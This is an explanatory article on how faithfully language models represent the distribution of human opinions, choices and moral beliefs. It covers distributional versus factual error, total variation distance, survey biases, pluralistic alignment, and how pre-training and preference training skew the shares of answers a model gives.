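# How faithfully language models represent human ethics, choices and beliefs

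## Being wrong about facts and being wrong about what people think

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next fragment, picks one, adds it and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Because these models were trained on a large amount of human writing, people use them to learn about other people. Researchers try out survey questions on them before surveying people, or use them in place of experimental subjects, and ordinary users ask them what others would think of a decision. For these uses, a model must accurately represent what people value, choose and believe. This is different from getting facts right, and a model can do either without the other.

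### Training, and three ways to convey a picture of people

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay on the AI company Anthropic's research blog, describes two phases of training. In the first, pre-training, the developer gives the model the beginnings of books, news articles, computer code and forum threads, and adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) so that it assigns a higher probability to the real continuation. A model at this stage, before it has been taught to be helpful, is called a *base model*. To predict text about people, it needs some working account of people. In one of the essay's examples, a base model completes a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants too. The model has David give her a lukewarm reference, which it could not have done if it had learned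 only grammar and vocabulary.

*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. The developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and adjusts the parameters again to favour the replies it prefers. This makes helpful, accurate and thoughtful replies more likely and harmful or inaccurate ones less likely. The developer trains the model partly on example answers and partly with rewards, using a score that stands for human approval to choose which replies to strengthen. Marks and colleagues think of the Assistant as one of the characters the model can play, and of post-training as bringing out and refining that character, though they are unsure how fully this explains an assistant's behaviour.

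A finished model can still write many characters, and it can convey what people are like in three ways. The simplest is to answer for itself. If a user asks whether breaking a promise to a friend is wrong, the user may well take the Assistant's reply for the normal view, even though it is not a claim about the public. The model can also play a person. A researcher describes, say, a 45-year-old Republican woman in Ohio who left school at 18, and asks the model to answer as she would. This is *persona prompting*, and a few hundred such answers, treated as survey responses, make up a *synthetic sample*. If the description comes from one real person's earlier answers or records, the simulated copy is a *digital twin*. Third, the researcher can ask the model to describe a group, for example by estimating what percentage of Americans would agree with a statement.

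The percentages that a model gives in reply to that last question are its *described distribution*. Its *enacted distribution* is the spread of answers it gives over many runs, or the probabilities it puts on each answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) found that the two can differ widely in the same model, so a good result for one does not imply a good result for the other.

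### Two kinds of error

A *factual error* is a false statement about something that has a correct answer. A model makes a *distributional error* when it misrepresents the share of people who hold each view or make each choice.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), an early test of truthfulness, shows how a language model can be wrong about facts without being wrong about what people think. Lin and colleagues observed that a model can give a false answer for two different reasons. It may have learned too little from its training text. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, which is in fact 152,643, and a bigger model would probably do better. Or the model may have learned a false claim that is common in the text. Many people have written that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, so a program that predicts human text is likely to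 repeat it. Lin and colleagues call false answers that are likely in the training text "imitative falsehoods".

TruthfulQA tested language models on 817 questions, on subjects from health and law to conspiracy theories, that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful replies, answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. Within each family of models, the larger versions generally did worse. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one sixty times smaller. When asked about smashing a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave an uninformative remark about glass and reflected light, while the largest repeated the superstition that it brings bad luck. The larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions made by changing one to three words in each original question, which suggests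 that size was not simply making models worse at answering questions.

The 94% comes from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access, so it doesn't show how many people are free of these misconceptions. The 58% is not a general error rate, because the team wrote the questions to elicit wrong answers from GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right. The models tested date from 2021 or earlier, but a model can still get facts wrong because it repeats what people mistakenly believe.

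The test required only that some people would answer each question falsely, so its scores don't show how common a false answer is. Lin and colleagues ran the models on a setting that always returns the most likely wording. If half of all people believe that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, a model that always repeats this is wrong about mirrors and also makes it look as if everyone believes it. If only a tenth believe it, the model misrepresents people even more, but its score would be the same. "Faithful to people" here means only that the model reproduces something people really do say.

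Now take a model with the opposite fault. It never states a falsehood about mirrors, or about whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A researcher has it play a thousand adults, and 990 of them give the same correct answers. But if 300 of a thousand real adults believe that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, the transcripts misrepresent them badly, and a health agency that relied on them would wrongly conclude that the public doesn't need a leaflet on the subject. Checking the replies one by one wouldn't reveal the problem, because a real person could have given any of them and the error is in how many gave each answer.

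Moral and political questions usually have no factual answer, but a model can still be wrong about how people answer them. For example, a fact-checker cannot look up whether to report a friend who cheated in an exam, so no single reply counts as a factual error. But a model can still give the wrong figure for the share of people who would report the friend.

The categories overlap in one case, when a model explicitly misstates how many people hold a view. If it says 90% do when the figure is 50%, it has made a factual error. It still makes sense to class this as a distributional error, because the model is wrong about who believes what. Distributional errors can run in any direction. When they make people look more moral, cooperative or rational than they are, the result is an *idealised picture*.

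### Putting a number on the mismatch

To compare distributional errors, researchers need a measure of the gap between two sets of percentages. A common one is *total variation distance*. For each possible answer, take the difference between the human share and the model's share, ignoring the sign; add the differences up; halve the total. In symbols, with pᵢ for the share of people who give answer i and qᵢ for the share of the model's replies that do:

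TV = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The result runs from 0, where the two distributions are identical, to 1, where they have no overlap at all. Suppose a question has three possible answers:

| Answer | People | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| B | 30% | 8% | 22 points |
| C | 20% | 2% | 18 points |

The differences add up to 80 points, and half of that is 40 points, or 0.40. There is a concrete way to read this number: 40 of every 100 simulated respondents would have to change their answer before the model matched the public. (The halving is there because each misplaced respondent counts twice, once as a surplus under A and once as a shortage under B or C.)

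Answer A is the most common both among people and in the model's output, so a test that checks only whether the top answers match would count the model as a success. But 20% of the public chose C, compared with only 2% of the model's answers.

The example is invented but realistic. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick among three options with odds of 50, 30 and 20%, and repeated the request 200 times. The model picked them roughly 98, 2 and 1% of the time, a distance of about 0.48 from the requested odds. The instructions gave the model the right percentages, so ignorance of public opinion cannot explain this result. A distributional error can come from not knowing what people think or from failing to spread the answers out.

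Total variation distance measures how far a model's answers are from people's, but not in which direction. If people answer 50/30/20, a model at 90/8/2 and a model at 10/30/60 both score 0.40. If A is "I would hand in the lost wallet" and C is "I would keep it", the first model portrays people as more honest than their answers suggest, and the second as less honest. Anyone checking whether a model idealises people therefore also has to look at the sign of the differences. The measure also doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so shifting a respondent from "strongly agree" to "agree" counts as much as shifting one all the way to "strongly disagree". Very small distances are hard to interpret, because two surveys of a hundred people each will differ a little by chance.

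### Four things a model could be matching

The calculation requires a human distribution for comparison, and questions about conduct have more than one. A model's answers could be meant to match what is right, what people say is right, what people say they do, or what they actually do.

Social scientists already separate some of these targets. An *injunctive norm* is what people think ought to be done, and a *descriptive norm* is what people in fact do. *The Role of Network Structure and Initial Group Norm Distributions* (2019) illustrates both with recycling, where the injunctive norm is that everyone ought to recycle and the descriptive norm is that many people don't. The same example covers all four targets. Whether households ought to recycle is a question for ethics and environmental science, and a poll can't settle it. A poll can measure how many people think households ought to recycle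 and how many say they do, but finding out how many actually recycle requires checking their bins.

What people say they do can be very different from what they do. In *Religious Worship Attendance in America*, Pope (2024) compared Americans' reports of attending services with the movements of about 2.1 million smartphones from April 2019 to February 2020. He counted a visit when a phone was at a place of worship on that religion's main day of worship.

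| Attendance | Share who report it in a survey | Share in the phone data |
|---|---|---|
| At least once a year | 46% | 73% |
| At least monthly | 30% | 21% |
| Weekly | 22% | 5% |

The weekly row is the most striking, even though Pope counted anyone with at least 36 visits in 47 weeks as attending weekly. Counting visits on any day of the week raises the figure only to 9%, which Pope considers too high because it includes parents dropping children off at a church preschool. The phone data omit some worshippers, because some people leave their phones at home, especially Orthodox Jews on the Sabbath, and some congregations meet in schools or rented rooms. But 87% of the people Pope surveyed about this said they always or almost always take their phones with them, and the remainder is too small to close the gap between 5% and 22%.

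In the yearly row, the gap is reversed, with more people attending than saying they do. Pope suggests this is because the surveys tell respondents to leave out funerals and similar events. So what people report can differ from what they do because the two measures count different events, and not only because people want to look good.

The figure a model should give depends on its task. If it is playing a survey respondent, it should exaggerate as respondents do, so about 22 in every 100 simulated Americans should claim to attend weekly. If a church is using it to plan how many regulars to expect, 22% is too high. A model that has not been told which is meant has to guess, and some evidence suggests that it may answer a question about what people do with what they approve of. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, argue that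 post-training pushes models towards predicting the behaviour people endorse rather than their actual behaviour. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) reports that models' answers shift from what is statistically likely towards an ideal.

### Surveys are an imperfect standard

There is no equivalent of the phone data for opinions, so researchers usually rely on surveys. Some kinds of people rarely answer surveys, and those who do tend to give answers that make them look good. The self-described weekly worshippers in Pope's paper probably did this, though faulty memory may also have contributed.

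Elections allow a check on this, because officials count the votes. *Correcting Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Turnout Estimation Using Callback Data* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied a mail survey about the 2020 US presidential election. More than 85% of those who returned it said that they had voted, but official turnout was 66.4% of eligible voters. The survey's records of repeated mailings suggest that part of the difference arose because non-voters were less likely to reply. Reported turnout was 87.9% among people who answered the first mailing and 81.9% among those who needed a second. To match the official total, turnout among those who never replied must have been about 42.4%. That estimate assumes that respondents answered truthfully. If some falsely claimed to have voted, turnout among non-respondents was higher.

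Even the best-run polls get answers from only a small share of the people they approach. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) covers a survey from May and June 2026 in which 87% of the invited panel members took part. But only 12% of the people originally approached had answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those invited to join the panel had agreed, and 40% of those were still active. Multiplied together, the four rates give an overall response rate of about 3%. A low rate is not a problem in itself if the people who answer resemble those who don't. Pew tries to achieve this by recruiting extra members of under-represented groups and by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on age, education, race, religion, party and past vote. Weighting cannot help if, for example, the young people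 who answer think differently from demographically similar young people who don't. Estimates for small groups are also less precise. Only 835 of the 9,750 respondents were under 30, so the margin of error for that group is 4.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the whole sample.

Politics is one area where people who answer polls do differ from those who don't. The people most likely to answer a poll are now also the most likely to vote Democratic for president, according to Pew Research Center's *Why have polls underestimated Donald Trump?* (2025). The survey-research project *Why Are Surveys Struggling to Estimate Vote Shares* found that Trump supporters in 2020 were less likely to respond to political surveys and, in one long-running election study, less likely to finish if they did respond.

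Surveys are still useful for judging models, but their errors limit what a comparison can prove. A model that correctly put weekly worship at 5% would be 0.17 from the survey figure in total variation distance, while one that matched the survey exactly would score 0 despite overstating how many Americans worship weekly. The turnout survey is off by about 0.19 on the same scale. So if a model differs from a survey by 0.10 on a question about good conduct, survey error could explain the gap. That explanation is hard to believe at 0.40, and it is also weaker for opinion questions on which no answer looks better than another.

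### One best answer, or the spread of views

A model often should not reflect the spread of human views, although the discussion so far assumes that it should. Someone who asks how much of a medicine to take wants the right dose. If a fifth of the public holds a dangerous misconception about that medicine, an assistant that reflected public views in proportion would pass the misconception on to one patient in five.

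*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) offers terms for distinguishing the cases, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still uses. A model has *distributional pluralism* with respect to a population if, for any question, it is as likely to give each answer as that population is. It has *Overton pluralism* if its response lays out all the reasonable answers; the name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views a public regards as acceptable at a given time. It has *steerable pluralism* if it can faithfully take on a particular perspective when asked.

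The same question, such as whether a grown-up child should take in an ailing parent, can call for Overton, steerable or distributional pluralism. A daughter who has to decide is best served by the Overton kind, which gives the range of reasonable views and the reasons behind them. A teacher preparing a class on Confucian ethics needs a steerable model that can answer from within that tradition. A ministry estimating demand for care homes needs a distributional model, because it has to know how many families would say yes. Sorensen and colleagues list simulating populations and piloting surveys among the uses of distributional pluralism, but say it is unwanted in customer support, where the operator needs tight control over the model's output.

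The kinds of pluralism can also conflict. An answer that gives three views a paragraph each does reasonably well at Overton pluralism, but it also implies that the views are about equally common. If the true split is 50/30/20, a reader who infers equal thirds is off by 0.17. Sorensen and colleagues recognise this danger of false balance and propose that models state how much support each view has, which requires getting the shares right. Their distinction between questions with one correct answer and questions with several reasonable ones also has a weakness. They count an answer as correct if it can be conclusively verified or if the overwhelming majority of people would agree with it, so a misconception that nearly everyone shared would pass as correct under the second test.

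Distributional pluralism also requires someone to specify the population. This is easy for a poll of American adults, but not for a general assistant with users all over the world. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose distribution a system like ChatGPT should match, but leave the question open. They add that for many open-ended questions, nobody knows whether any record exists of how often people give each answer.

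## Why learning to imitate text can distort the picture of people

A base model learns from what people have written, and some people write more than others. A model could therefore predict text perfectly and still misrepresent how common each view is in the population. Post-training then shifts these proportions again, towards the answers that developers and their raters prefer. Some researchers still expect a well-chosen prompt to recover what each group thinks, because predicting text well requires inferring who is writing.

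### Perfect prediction gives the shares of text

During pre-training, the developer scores the model on the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. The penalty, known as *cross-entropy*, is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is large when the model gave the actual continuation a low probability. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Suppose that "Breaking a promise to a friend is" continues with "wrong" in 60% of texts and with "sometimes fine" in the other 40%. A model that gives the two continuations 60% and 40% has an average penalty of 0.67. A model that gives them 99% and 1% has an average penalty of 1.85, because it receives a large penalty whenever "sometimes fine" follows.

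Base models often come close to this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that cross-entropy training naturally produces *calibration*, meaning that answers to which a model assigns a 60% probability are right about 60% of the time. It reprints OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the argument from single fragments of text to the meaning of whole answers, provided the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed.

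In the arithmetic above, dropping the minority continuation raises the cross-entropy penalty, which discourages a model from erasing minority answers. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue instead, in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, that cross-entropy itself erases differences within a group because it rewards the likelier output. They did find flattened answers, but all four models they tested were post-trained, so post-training may have caused the flattening.

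A base model matches the proportions in its training text. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) describes this text as coming from a population of people with different beliefs and desires, each of whom forms an intention to communicate something and then produces an utterance. The training data contains only the utterances, and a language model is a smoothed version of their distribution.

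Now take 100 people, of whom 70 hold view A and 30 hold view B, and suppose that the B-holders write three times as much. For every 70 texts that support A, there are 90 that support B:

Share of text for A = 70 × 1 / (70 × 1 + 30 × 3) = 70 / 160 ≈ 44%

A model that learned this text perfectly would be off by 0.26 in total variation distance and would show the majority view as the minority one. Training on more text of the same kind would only make the 44% more precise. Recovering the 70% would require knowing how much each side writes per person, which the text usually doesn't record.

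### Who writes, and what they leave out

The factor of three is invented, but some people do write more than others. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) defends using language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, but accepts that internet users don't represent most of the populations that social scientists study.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled documents from the training data of three open model families and used two language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In Olmo 3's main pre-training data, 3.84% of about 474,000 documents leaned left and 2.17% leaned right, a ratio of 1.77 to 1. The ratio was 2.27 for Falcon2's data and 2.55 for Pythia's. The real imbalance may be larger, because in a check on news articles the method identified 75% of the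 right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

Ceron and colleagues also asked the models about 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites. Across eight policy issues, the models' positions had a correlation of 0.88 with those in the training data. This correlation is strong, but it rests on only eight issues and doesn't prove that the text caused the models' positions. Because the study counts documents, and one prolific columnist can write hundreds of them, the ratio of 1.77 doesn't show how many people wrote on each side or how readers who write nothing would divide.

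A second distortion would remain even if everyone wrote the same amount, because people don't write down everything they do. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, call the gap between how often things happen and how often text mentions them *reporting bias*. They measured it in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006:

| Phrase | Mentions | Phrase | Mentions |
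|---|---|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 | hugged | 610,040 |
| was late | 368,922 | was on time | 23,997 |
| won the race | 66,011 | lost the race | 10,430 |
| plane crash or accident | 603,933 | motorcycle crash or accident | 269,158 |

In 2006, the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes. Some of the "was late" mentions are presumably from sentences like "it was late", but a program that extracted only claims about persons found 31,168 mentions of being late and 14 of being on time.

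Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for reporting bias. Speakers favour what interests people, and they leave out what their listeners already know, so nobody mentions "the man with two legs". *The World of an Octopus* (2021) similarly found that text is less likely to state the colour of an object that has only one typical colour. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that reporting bias may explain why models have trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones, since writers discuss unusual events at length and take ordinary ones for granted.

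Reporting bias can make people look worse as well as better. A model that treated the counts as real frequencies would overestimate how often people murder, arrive late and win races. Opinions could plausibly follow the same pattern, with people arguing for contested views and leaving shared ones unsaid, but these studies covered only events and physical facts.

Moral language may be biased towards ideals. Codes of conduct, sermons, advice columns and children's books mostly state what people should do, and eulogies tend to omit people's faults. If such writing makes up much of what a model learns about promises or charity, the model could treat the injunctive norm (what people should do) as the descriptive one (what people do). This is a conjecture. Crime reports and novels describe plenty of bad conduct, and either kind of text could outweigh the other. Testing the idea would require counting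 how often text about promises states the rule and how often it shows a person keeping or breaking a promise, then comparing the second count with how people behave.

Developers also filter their training data to remove text they consider low-quality. A filter that prefers polished writing could remove the blunt or badly spelled posts in which some people give their real opinions. The available measurement doesn't support this worry for political lean. In Olmo 3's pre-training data, Ceron and colleagues found a left-to-right ratio of 1.77 in the broad collection of web text used for most of the training and 1.66 in the more heavily filtered collection used at the end. That comparison can't show whether filtering removed frank accounts of selfishness or cheating, so its effect on how the data represents people's morals is still a guess. The left-to-right ratios were much higher in the two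 post-training datasets, at 6.28 for the example answers and 4.46 for the preference data, although political documents were rarer there.

### How reward training sharpens answers

After pre-training and a round of training on example answers, many developers train the model on human preferences. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure. The model writes two replies to the same prompt and a human rater picks the better one. The developer then fits a reward, a number for each reply, so that differences in reward predict the raters' choices. Under the usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, the chance that a rater prefers reply 1 to reply 2 is

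exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

A reward difference of 1 means that raters prefer the first reply 73% of the time. With no difference, they are split evenly.

Finally, the developer adjusts the model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the starting ones. The number β sets how heavily that movement is penalized, so a small β lets the model move far from its starting probabilities to increase reward. Rafailov and colleagues note that the KL term is there partly to keep the model's output varied and stop it from settling on a single high-reward answer.

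With only two possible answers, the best solution takes a few lines. Let p be the starting probability of the first answer and q its new probability. The developer wants the q that maximises

q·r₁ + (1 − q)·r₂ − β [ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ]

At the maximum, the slope with respect to q is zero, which gives

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + (r₁ − r₂)/β

Taking exponentials of both sides shows that training multiplies the starting odds by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). For any number of answers, each answer's new probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of the general case.

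Suppose a model asked whether it would report a friend who cheated in an exam starts out saying yes 60% of the time and no 40%. Raters prefer the "yes" reply by a reward difference of 1, and β is 0.5. The starting odds are 1.5 to 1, and training multiplies them by exp(2), or about 7.4, to give 11 to 1. The model now says yes about 92% of the time. Other settings give very different results:

| Reward difference | β | Yes / no after training |
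|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 60 / 40 |
| 1 in favour of yes | 1 | 80 / 20 |
| 1 in favour of yes | 0.5 | 92 / 8 |
| 1 in favour of yes | 0.1 | Over 99.9 / under 0.1 |
| 1 in favour of no | 0.5 | 17 / 83 |

The 92% is higher than both the starting model's 60% and the 73% of comparisons in which raters preferred "yes", so the model ends up more one-sided than either the text or the raters. Reward can also turn a minority answer into the usual one, as in the last row.

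The effect can add to the skew in the text. In the earlier example, 30% of people held view B, but it made up 56% of the text. If raters also preferred B by a reward difference of 1 and β were 0.5, the model would give B about 90% of the time.

Whether this idealises people depends on which replies the raters prefer, because the formula does not inherently favour virtuous ones. A rater who prefers the reply "I would report my friend" has judged it the better reply, but might well not report a friend in real life. If raters usually favour the honest or generous reply, the reward will move the model's answers from what people do towards what they approve of. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training produces this shift.

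Developers want this sharpening for questions of fact, so that the model doesn't repeat common misconceptions. It is a problem when the same training also affects answers that are supposed to show how people differ.

The derivation describes the exact optimum, which real training only approximates, and doesn't cover questions unlike those in the preference data. It also doesn't cover training on example answers, which *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found can leave a model's answers either too narrow or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

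### Raters' preference for the familiar

According to the table, a reward that treats two answers equally leaves them at 60/40. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that ties of this kind are rarer than they seem, because people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this *typicality bias*, and they model the reward as

r = true quality + α × ln(starting probability) + noise

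If α is above zero, a reply that is more likely under the base model gets a higher reward than an equally good but less likely one.

*Verbalized Sampling* tested this on 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The reply that a base model found likelier tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The paper estimates the strength of this tendency, α, at 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from GLM 4.5. The pairs were matched on correctness but not on every other quality that makes a reply good, so clearer writing could explain some of the effect.

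With the biased reward, the general solution raises each starting probability to the power 1 + α/β. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.5, the power is 2.14, and two equally good answers that began at 60/40 end up at about 70/30. If β is 0.1, they end up at about 94/6. These figures are only illustrative, because the team estimated α from the average probability per fragment, while the formula uses the probability of the whole reply. As the power grows, nearly all the probability goes to whichever answer was most common at the start. Better reward models wouldn't remove the effect, because a reward that fits the ratings perfectly also reproduces the raters' taste. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that collecting more ratings doesn't help either.

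Typicality bias makes people seem to agree more than they do, but it doesn't by itself make them look better. If most text about queues describes people pushing in, the bias would make a model more likely to say that people push in.

### An assistant playing a person

Post-training rewards each answer separately, but it also gives the model a character, the helpful and careful Assistant. When a researcher asks a post-trained model to answer as a Republican woman from Ohio, the result may be the Assistant's impression of her. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) builds on Marks and colleagues' account of the Assistant and calls this "second-order simulation". It suggests that this narrows the range of answers, because the same character plays every simulated person. A base model has no fixed character of this kind and can continue an interview with the woman directly.

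The same account implies that a post-trained model could be good at estimating what percentage of people hold an opinion, even if it imitates individual people badly. A helpful assistant will answer a factual question about public opinion using the information it has.

Grief-Albert and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation. A simpler one is that post-training reduces the variety of output in general, and the Assistant's character plays no part. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to look inside a model and check whether its simulated people share the same internal mechanisms. Of the explanations so far, the one involving the Assistant's character has the least direct evidence.

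### The case that prompts can recover each group's views

The opposing view is strong because it is consistent with the 44% figure. A model trained on a mixture of many people's writing will get the overall shares wrong if some people write more than others. But researchers rarely need the raw mixture. They can tell the model who is speaking, and it should then draw on what that kind of person writes.

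Andreas demonstrated the idea with an artificial encyclopedia. Type A authors believed one set of statements, type B authors another, and type O authors everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each type wrote a third of the articles. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without telling it who had written what. Of the articles the model then produced, 31% were consistent with a type A author, 33% with type B, and the rest only with type O. By the fifth statement of an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the model's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to its average for type A articles, 89% of the model's output was type A.

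The model learned to keep track of the author, though it had no built-in notion of one, because knowing who wrote the first five statements helps to predict the sixth. Andreas points to a similar result on real text. Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings, and a single unit came to indicate whether a review was positive or negative, with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit's value changed the tone of the reviews the model wrote. On TruthfulQA, a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of true answers from about 38% to 58%.

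The encyclopedia example also shows the limits of the argument. The model produced the three types of article in about equal numbers because each type of author had written a third of the articles. If the types had been equally numerous but each type B author had written three times as many articles as each author of the other types, about 60% of the model's articles would have been type B, even though the model would have been just as good at recognising an author.

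Argyle and colleagues turned this line of thought into a research method. They define *algorithmic fidelity* as how accurately the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in a range of human groups. A model with high fidelity should meet four criteria:

- People cannot tell its responses from human ones.
- Readers can infer from a response the background and attitudes that the prompt described.
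- The responses follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
- The responses show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data do.

To correct for who writes, they take real backgrounds from a representative survey, write each as a first-person description and have the model answer once for each. In symbols, they replace the text's mixture of backgrounds with the population's:

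P(view) = Σ P(view | background) × P

In one test, GPT-3 and human participants each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Argyle and colleagues then showed 7,675 of the lists to 2,873 people, who judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be human. This is good evidence for the first criterion, but responses that are each believable can still occur in the wrong proportions. Only the fourth criterion concerns patterns across many responses, and a model could meet it by getting the differences between groups right, even if its figures for every group were too high.

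Argyle and colleagues state that the correction works only if the model gets P(view | background) right. Two versions of the earlier example show how much this matters. Suppose half the population is young and half is old, and that 50% of the young and 10% of the old hold view B, which is 30% overall.

| Who writes three times as much | B's share of people | B's share of text | After weighting by age |
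|---|---|---|---|
| The young, whatever their view | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| B-holders, whatever their age | 30% | 56% | 50% |

In the first row the weighting works perfectly. In the second it hardly helps, because B-holders write more even within each age group, so the model gets their share wrong among both young and old. Pollsters have the same problem when the young people who answer differ from those who don't. A fuller description helps as far as it captures what makes some people write more, so adding party and ideology to age should bring the estimate closer to 30%.

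Reporting bias may also be less of an obstacle than the counts suggest, because text can imply things that it seldom states. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and that "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day. A program that only counts mentions would miss this, but a good predictor of text can use it. Earlier studies had found that smaller models exaggerate reporting bias. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models on the typical colours of objects and found that very large ones, such as PaLM and GPT-3, overcame some of this bias. It is harder to say whether the same holds for how often people lie or give to charity, because no sentence presupposes the answer as clearly as "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs.

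The main objection to the prompting argument is that real text seldom comes with a description of its author. Wang and colleagues point out that text mentioning a blind person, for example, often comes from a sighted writer. A prompt that names a group may therefore bring out what outsiders think of it. To test this, they recruited 3,200 participants across 16 identities. Some answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The team then used six measures to assess which set of answers each of four models' replies resembled more.

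On a question about what life is like for the group, the replies were significantly closer to the outsiders' version in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 of 24 for non-binary people and 23 of 24 for White people. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. The effect depended on the question. For White people, it appeared in only 15 of 48 comparisons on questions where identity is merely relevant, such as immigration. The effect did not appear in tasks such as judging whether a message is offensive.

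Wang and colleagues also tried replacing labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, because a text more often comes with its writer's name than with a racial label. For Black men and women, this often brought the replies closer to what members of the group had written, though not all the way. The result shows that a label can distort a model's replies and that a better prompt can correct some of the distortion. The models date from 2023 and were all post-trained, so the experiment can't show how much of the problem was already present in the base models.

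### What each side predicts

Both sides expect a base model with no description of the speaker to lean towards the people who write most, so that result wouldn't settle anything. They differ on the following tests:

| Test | If the distortion is hard to undo | If a good prompt can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Describe people to a base model and compare each group with real members | Errors remain, towards the group's heaviest writers or outsiders' ideas of it | Shares are close to the group's own |
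| Weight the simulated groups to match the population | The total is still wrong | The total is close to the real one |
| Give the same descriptions to a post-trained model | Answers bunch together within each group | Answers stay as varied as the group's |
| Use a larger model | The skew stays | Errors shrink |

Argyle and colleagues based their argument on GPT-3 before developers routinely trained models on human preferences, so a failure on the third test would be evidence against post-training more than against their argument.

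Comparing a model's described and enacted distributions would help show where an error comes from. If the training text has misled the model about what people think, both should be wrong in the same direction. If the cause is reward training or the Assistant's character, the model may state the right percentages but fail to act them out. An accurate described distribution is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the model may have learned the results of published polls in its training text.

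Researchers can separate the two effects of human ratings by asking a model questions on which no answer is more admirable than another. Typicality bias should narrow the model's answers to these questions too, towards whatever is most common in text. If the narrowing comes mainly from raters' approval of good conduct, it should appear mostly on moral questions and favour the more virtuous option, even when most people would choose the other.

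## Comparisons with opinion surveys

Researchers can test how accurately a model represents people's opinions by giving it a questionnaire that a representative sample has already answered. They keep the wording and answer options the same, convert the model's output into percentages for each answer, and measure how far these are from the human percentages, both for the whole population and for each group within it.

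A model's percentages can come from its own answers, from answers it gives as different personas, or from its direct estimates of what a group thinks. These methods test different things, so an eight-point error from one isn't comparable with an eight-point error from another.

The researcher also needs a benchmark to judge how large the distance is. Some studies use the gap between two real groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. Others use the distance that results from guessing that every answer is equally popular.

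### Whose views the early models shared

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a test built from 1,498 questions that Pew had asked its American panel. It compared the probabilities that nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs assigned to each answer with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The gap between the models and these groups was about as wide as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Asking a model to answer as a member of a group narrowed the gap only slightly.

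The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while the answers of models that OpenAI had trained on human feedback were closest to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. The models reflected the views of people over 65 and widowed people less well than those of most other groups. One of the models trained on human feedback, text-davinci-003, put more than 99% of its probability on approving of President Biden, which is far more agreement than in any large group of Americans.

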